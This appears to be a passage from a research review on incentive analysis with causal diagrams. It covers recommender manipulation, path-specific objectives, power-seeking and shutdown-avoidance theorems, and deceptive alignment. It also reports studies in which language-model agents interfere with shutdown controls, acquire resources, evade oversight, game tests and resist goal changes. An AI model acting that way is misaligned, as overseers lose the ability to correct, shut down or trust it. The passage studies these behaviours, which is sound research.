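"All" ignores exact ties, which have probability zero. Both losses are averages over all goals, counting zero for each goal that favours the other value of *S*. With three outcomes available, the best of the four final states is worth 4/5 on average and "off" is worth 1/2, and the difference is the 0.30 loss. The best of A, B and C is worth 3/4 on average, which is 0.05 less than the best of all four.

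The last row equals the POWER of "on" minus the POWER of "off" because the decision to stay on affects the utility only through *S*, so reversing *S* has the same effect as reversing the decision. For each goal, both methods here use the utility of running minus the utility of being off. A control incentive is present if this difference isn't zero, whatever its sign or size. The difference in POWER is the average of these differences over all goals, so it doesn't show how many are positive and how many are negative.

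Combining the methods adds information when *S* is not a bottleneck. Suppose deciding to stay on also lowers utility by 0.1, whatever happens to the machine afterwards. With all three outcomes available, the average advantage of deciding to stay on falls to 0.15. Running still contributes 0.25, and the decision itself subtracts 0.1. Counting which choices are optimal does not separate these two effects, and the path test does not measure their sizes.

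A developer could still use a missing path to rule out an incentive without choosing a distribution of goals or knowing the functions. Where there is a path, the calculation would give the direction of the incentive, which the path test does not. But the calculation would need a complete model of the environment and a distribution of goals, and different distributions would give different averages.

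Permutations could replace the distribution, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues, but they can conflict with the graph. Suppose the machine also has a light that ends up red or green, and the diagram has no arrow from the light to the utility. Every goal under study then gives "A with a red light" and "A with a green light" the same reward. If we swap the rewards of "A with a green light" and "B with a red light", the new goal depends on the colour, so it no longer fits the graph. To avoid this, the permutations would have to rearrange rewards among A, B, C and "off" regardless of the light's colour.

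This restriction would help with Thorstad's Dreamland, where an agent can choose among many harmless dreams. If the dreams differ only in details that have no arrow to the utility, they count as one outcome however many the modeller lists, and Dreamland no longer seems attractive. But the modeller would have to know which details are irrelevant to the agent's possible goals, so a combined result could not depend on the environment alone.

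## Removing control incentives and testing trained systems

Developers who find an unwanted path in a graph can try to redesign the system to remove that path. Everitt and colleagues show how this could work for their recommender system.

### Changing a recommender's objective

The recommender chooses posts *D* after observing a model *M* of the user's original opinions *O*. The posts help to shape the opinions *I* that the user ends up with. The designers want clicks, but they don't want the recommender to get them by manipulating people. They can choose between two objectives:

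```
Both:         O → M → D,   O → I,   D → I
Original:     D → C,   I → C     utility: C, the user's actual clicks
Redesigned:   D → P,   M → P     utility: P, the clicks that M predicts
```

The original objective admits a control incentive on the influenced opinions, through the path *D* → *I* → *C*. For example, emotional users may be easier to predict, so that posts that stir up emotions would lead to more clicks. Under the redesigned objective, no arrow leaves *I*, so it cannot have a control incentive. Predicted clicks still pass the path test, so the recommender has a reason to show people what they like.

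Suppose a user clicks on six of every ten calm posts and, at first, five of every ten inflammatory posts. Seeing many inflammatory posts changes the user's opinions and raises the five to nine. A recommender that maximizes actual clicks therefore shows inflammatory posts. It has a control incentive on the user's opinions, because it would get only five clicks instead of nine if it showed the same posts but the opinions were what they would have been under calm posts. A recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions shows calm posts, since the prediction is six clicks for calm posts and five for inflammatory ones.

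The redesign works only if the predictions leave out the effects of earlier posts on the user's opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Carey and his co-authors later proposed a variant that counts the clicks a user would make after seeing posts that change nobody's opinions. Researchers can't observe these clicks directly, but under certain assumptions they can infer them from gradual changes in users' behaviour.

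### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this idea into a general method. It is meant for "delicate" parts of the environment, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. One example is a person's political beliefs. Another is the market price of an asset, which may be illegal to influence deliberately.

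The method takes the nested counterfactual from the definition of a control incentive and uses it as a training objective. The designers first pick a default action. They then score each action by the utility it would bring if the delicate variable *Z* took the value it would have had under the default:

```
score of action a  =  expected U if the agent does a, but Z is as the default would leave it
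```

The agent's action cannot change the value of *Z* used in its score, so the graph of the training problem has no path from the action to *Z*. The action may still affect *Z* in the real environment, and its other effects count toward the score.

Designers can estimate the default value by simulating a policy they trust, by applying a rule for how *Z* normally changes, or by freezing *Z* at its current value. The redesigned recommender freezes the user's opinions, and one remedy for reward tampering freezes the reward function that the agent uses to judge future states. When effects unfold over several time steps, experiments alone can't identify the quantity the method needs, so designers must use a simulator or make further assumptions.

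Farquhar and colleagues add that removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if *Z* is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They don't know of a way to prove that a system is stable.

In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push the person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its options as if the person were going to stay on the path, so the short way looks worthless and the agent takes the long way. Under a corrected score that subtracts 11 for pushing, which neither agent saw in training, the standard agent gets −1 and the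 path-specific agent still gets 1.

They also tested a path-specific agent with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short way, which was now clear. It earned 1.43 points on average, or 0.9 on the corrected score. A path-specific agent will not push people to get past them, but its objective gives it no reason to avoid pushing them by accident.

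The second experiment uses a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020 to study "auto-induced distributional shift", in which a learning system changes the data it later receives. Neural networks recommend ten types of article to ten types of user. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever the networks show them. At regular intervals, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful. By default, the networks come to attract predictable users and make their tastes more predictable.

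Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the networks to different groups of users at each step, so that a network would not benefit from changing its own users' preferences. Farquhar and colleagues point out that swapping groups only weakens the incentive, because the networks eventually return to the same groups. When they ran the simulation, swapping reduced the change in preferences at first, but later the networks became more accurate and the preferences changed more.

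Farquhar and colleagues instead treated users' preferences as delicate and changed the score that determines which networks get copied. They ran 2,000 training steps with 100 random seeds. All three ways of estimating the default slowed the change in preferences, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. None of the three noticeably affected users' loyalty, which the designers had left the networks free to influence. But preferences still changed. They changed somewhat even when the recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users always come to like what they see.

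### Side effects and impact penalties

Carey and his co-authors define an *impact incentive* to cover changes of this kind. The analyst chooses a baseline policy, a distance measure and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some outcome of the chance factors puts the variable further than the threshold from its value under the baseline. The change doesn't have to help the agent.

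A graph admits an impact incentive on a variable if the decision has a path to that variable and a path to a utility, even if the two paths are separate. The redesigned recommender meets this condition because the posts it shows affect both the user's opinions and the predicted clicks.

For example, suppose a second user would click on seven of every ten inflammatory posts even with their original opinions, and on nine once their opinions have changed. The redesigned recommender shows this user inflammatory posts, since seven is more than six, and the user's opinions change as a side effect. The designers could respond with an impact penalty, such as subtracting three clicks if the opinions change. With calm posts as the baseline, the three objectives compare as follows:

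| Objective | Calm posts | Inflammatory posts | Control incentive on opinions? | Impact incentive on opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 6 | 9 | yes | yes |
| Predicted clicks | 6 | 7 | no | yes |
| Predicted clicks minus the penalty | 6 | 4 | yes | no |

The penalty in the last row makes the recommender choose calm posts, which leave the user's opinions alone, but it also adds an arrow from those opinions to the utility. If the recommender showed calm posts and the opinions changed anyway, its score would fall from 6 to 3, so it has a control incentive on the opinions. The recommender in the middle row changes the user's opinions even though it has no control incentive on them.

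Whether this new incentive is welcome depends on what should happen to the variable. Carey and his co-authors imagine political content creators drawing users into extremism. A recommender with an impact penalty could have a reason to counteract this, but one with a path-specific objective would not. But if the penalty measures distance from the opinions a user started with, it also gives the recommender a reason to interfere when a friend changes the user's mind. A path-specific objective is better suited to variables that people should be free to change for themselves.

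### When training produces a different goal

This kind of incentive analysis assumes that the trained system's utility is the designers' objective and that the system maximizes it. The 2021 theorem of Turner and colleagues also concerns optimal policies. In practice, training may produce a system that pursues the objective badly or pursues something else.

The conclusion drawn from a missing path holds whatever policy the system follows, even if the system performs poorly. A poorly trained system may fail to use a path that does exist, though. Turner and Tadepalli extended the power-seeking results to retargetable procedures partly because trained agents need not be even approximately optimal.

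The problem is more serious if the trained agent has a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, cite Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* for the objection that an agent may not learn to optimize its training reward. They give an example from the video game CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. A diagram with reaching the coin as the utility would correctly describe how the agent was trained, but it would misrepresent the goal the agent learned.

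The same could happen to the redesigned recommender. If predicted and actual clicks almost always agreed during training, the recommender might learn to pursue actual clicks, and the path through the user's opinions would return. Removing the path therefore rules out manipulation as a means only if the system has learned the objective in the designers' diagram.

Krakovna and Kramar accept that the learned goal may differ from the training reward, but argue that an agent would probably still avoid shutdown. They assume that training gives the agent some reward function for which its behaviour in training is optimal, and that every such function is equally likely. The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and neither option leads back to any state it saw in training.

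Since the training data contain none of these new states, swapping their rewards gives another goal that fits the training equally well. Shutdown brings its reward once, whereas a running agent can return to some states indefinitely. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, a state where the agent can stay forever counts ten times as much as one it visits once. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 8 and three states where the agent can stay forever have rewards of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The agent shuts down, because running is worth at most 5. But if shutdown swapped rewards with any of those three states, running would be worth 80.

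Every goal that favours shutdown corresponds to three that favour running, so at least three quarters of the goals favour running. In general, the share is at least *n*/(*n* + 1) if the agent can return often enough to each of *n* states.

The proof also assumes that no reward is negative. If the four rewards were −1, −2, −3 and −4, all 24 arrangements would favour shutdown, because a running agent would incur the same loss repeatedly. If the rewards were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent would shut down for only one goal in 4,000, compared with about one in eight if they were drawn between −1 and 1.

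The equal weighting of goals is also doubtful. Krakovna and Kramar mention two goals for CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Both extend a simple pattern from old levels to new ones, whereas most permutations of the rewards for new states follow no pattern. Thorstad's objection to counting permutations therefore still applies. Developers can also include shutdown in training, so that the shutdown state is no longer new and the theorem doesn't apply. Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and call for work on how likely these are to hold.

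*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that an agent with broad misaligned goals would behave well as long as it expected supervisors to penalize bad behaviour. It would then earn high rewards, so training would reinforce its misaligned goals. Once it noticed that training was over, it would seek power more directly. Unlike arguments that draw goals at random, this one requires an agent that already has such goals and understands how people are training it.

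### Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can also observe what trained systems do without first working out their goals. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten language models seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as interfering with shutdown controls or using resources assigned to someone else. Each task also had eight variants, and each model attempted every variant three times, for 1,680 runs. The researchers scored the runs mainly by checking the final state of the computer, not by interpreting the models' explanations.

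The models took a shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of these cases, taking shortcuts in about 17% of their runs, compared with about 2% for the other eight models. Three of the seven tasks accounted for 84.9% of cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

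Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not infer a motive from these actions. A model may take a shortcut because its instructions are ambiguous or because it has learned to associate certain actions with certain tasks. It may also be playing a role or treating the task as a test. The researchers tried to reduce these problems with realistic tasks and clearly marked procedures. But blocking the official procedure means the model can no longer both finish the task and obey the rule against the shortcut. The increase might therefore reflect how models prioritize these conflicting instructions rather than a general tendency to seek resources or survive. The overall rate also includes two variants in which the rules allowed the shortcut.

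*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a Linux computer, with 2,800 tasks across four conditions. The researchers looked for resource acquisition, evasion of oversight or resistance to termination that went beyond what a task required. One condition included a warning that the model would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. Other language models judged the records, and the researchers used human labels to correct for the judges' errors. The corrected rates ranged from 0 to about 5% per model. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so they are unlikely to have missed obvious cases. The models more often gamed the tests or resisted changes to their goals.

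These low rates are hard to interpret as evidence about instrumental convergence, because they could mean either that models don't pursue useful power or that extra power was of little use to them. In one of the tasks, a model sets up secure remote access and could also give itself a permanent way back in. Permanent access doesn't help with the task, so a model whose only goal is to complete it has no control incentive on its future access. A model with goals for later tasks might have one, because each run contains ten tasks and the model is given the full list at the start.

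Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested one family of models, OLMo-3, over the course of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward depends on an automatic check of the model's answer. On their benchmark, the models showed instrumental behaviour in 25.0% of cases before this stage, 46.1% around step 200 and 11.8% at the end. In preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% over the same stage.

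This is evidence against the simple view that optimizing a model for reward steadily makes it more power-seeking. However, the result covers one model family and one benchmark, and the judges agreed with one another only moderately, so Alparslan and colleagues advise caution about the absolute rates. The rates also can't be compared with those from the other two studies, which counted different behaviour in different settings.

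None of these three studies was designed to test a prediction drawn from a causal diagram. Farquhar and colleagues come closer in their recommender experiment, where they used a diagram to decide which path to remove and then measured the effect on users' preferences. But they ran the experiment in a simulation whose causal structure they already knew, and the diagram did not predict how much the preferences would change.

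A diagram can still be used to analyse the blocked procedure in *Instrumental Choices* after the fact. Suppose a model cares only about finishing its task. If the official procedure works just as well as the shortcut, some optimal policy doesn't use the shortcut, so there is no control incentive on what the shortcut changes. If only the shortcut works, every optimal policy uses it and the incentive appears. Shortcut use did increase when the official procedure was blocked, as this predicts. But a model with that goal would take the shortcut in every blocked run, and the total of 86 cases implies that the models took it in at most about 28% of those runs. Most of the time, they either cared about the rules as well or did not find the best policy for the task.

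A proper test would specify the diagram and the expected behaviour in advance. *Instrumental Choices* includes a suitable pair of variants. The rules allow the shortcut in both, but it helps with the task in only one, so the diagram for the other has no path from the shortcut to success. Researchers would still need independent evidence that the model is pursuing success at the task before they could treat a difference in behaviour between the variants as evidence about a control incentive.
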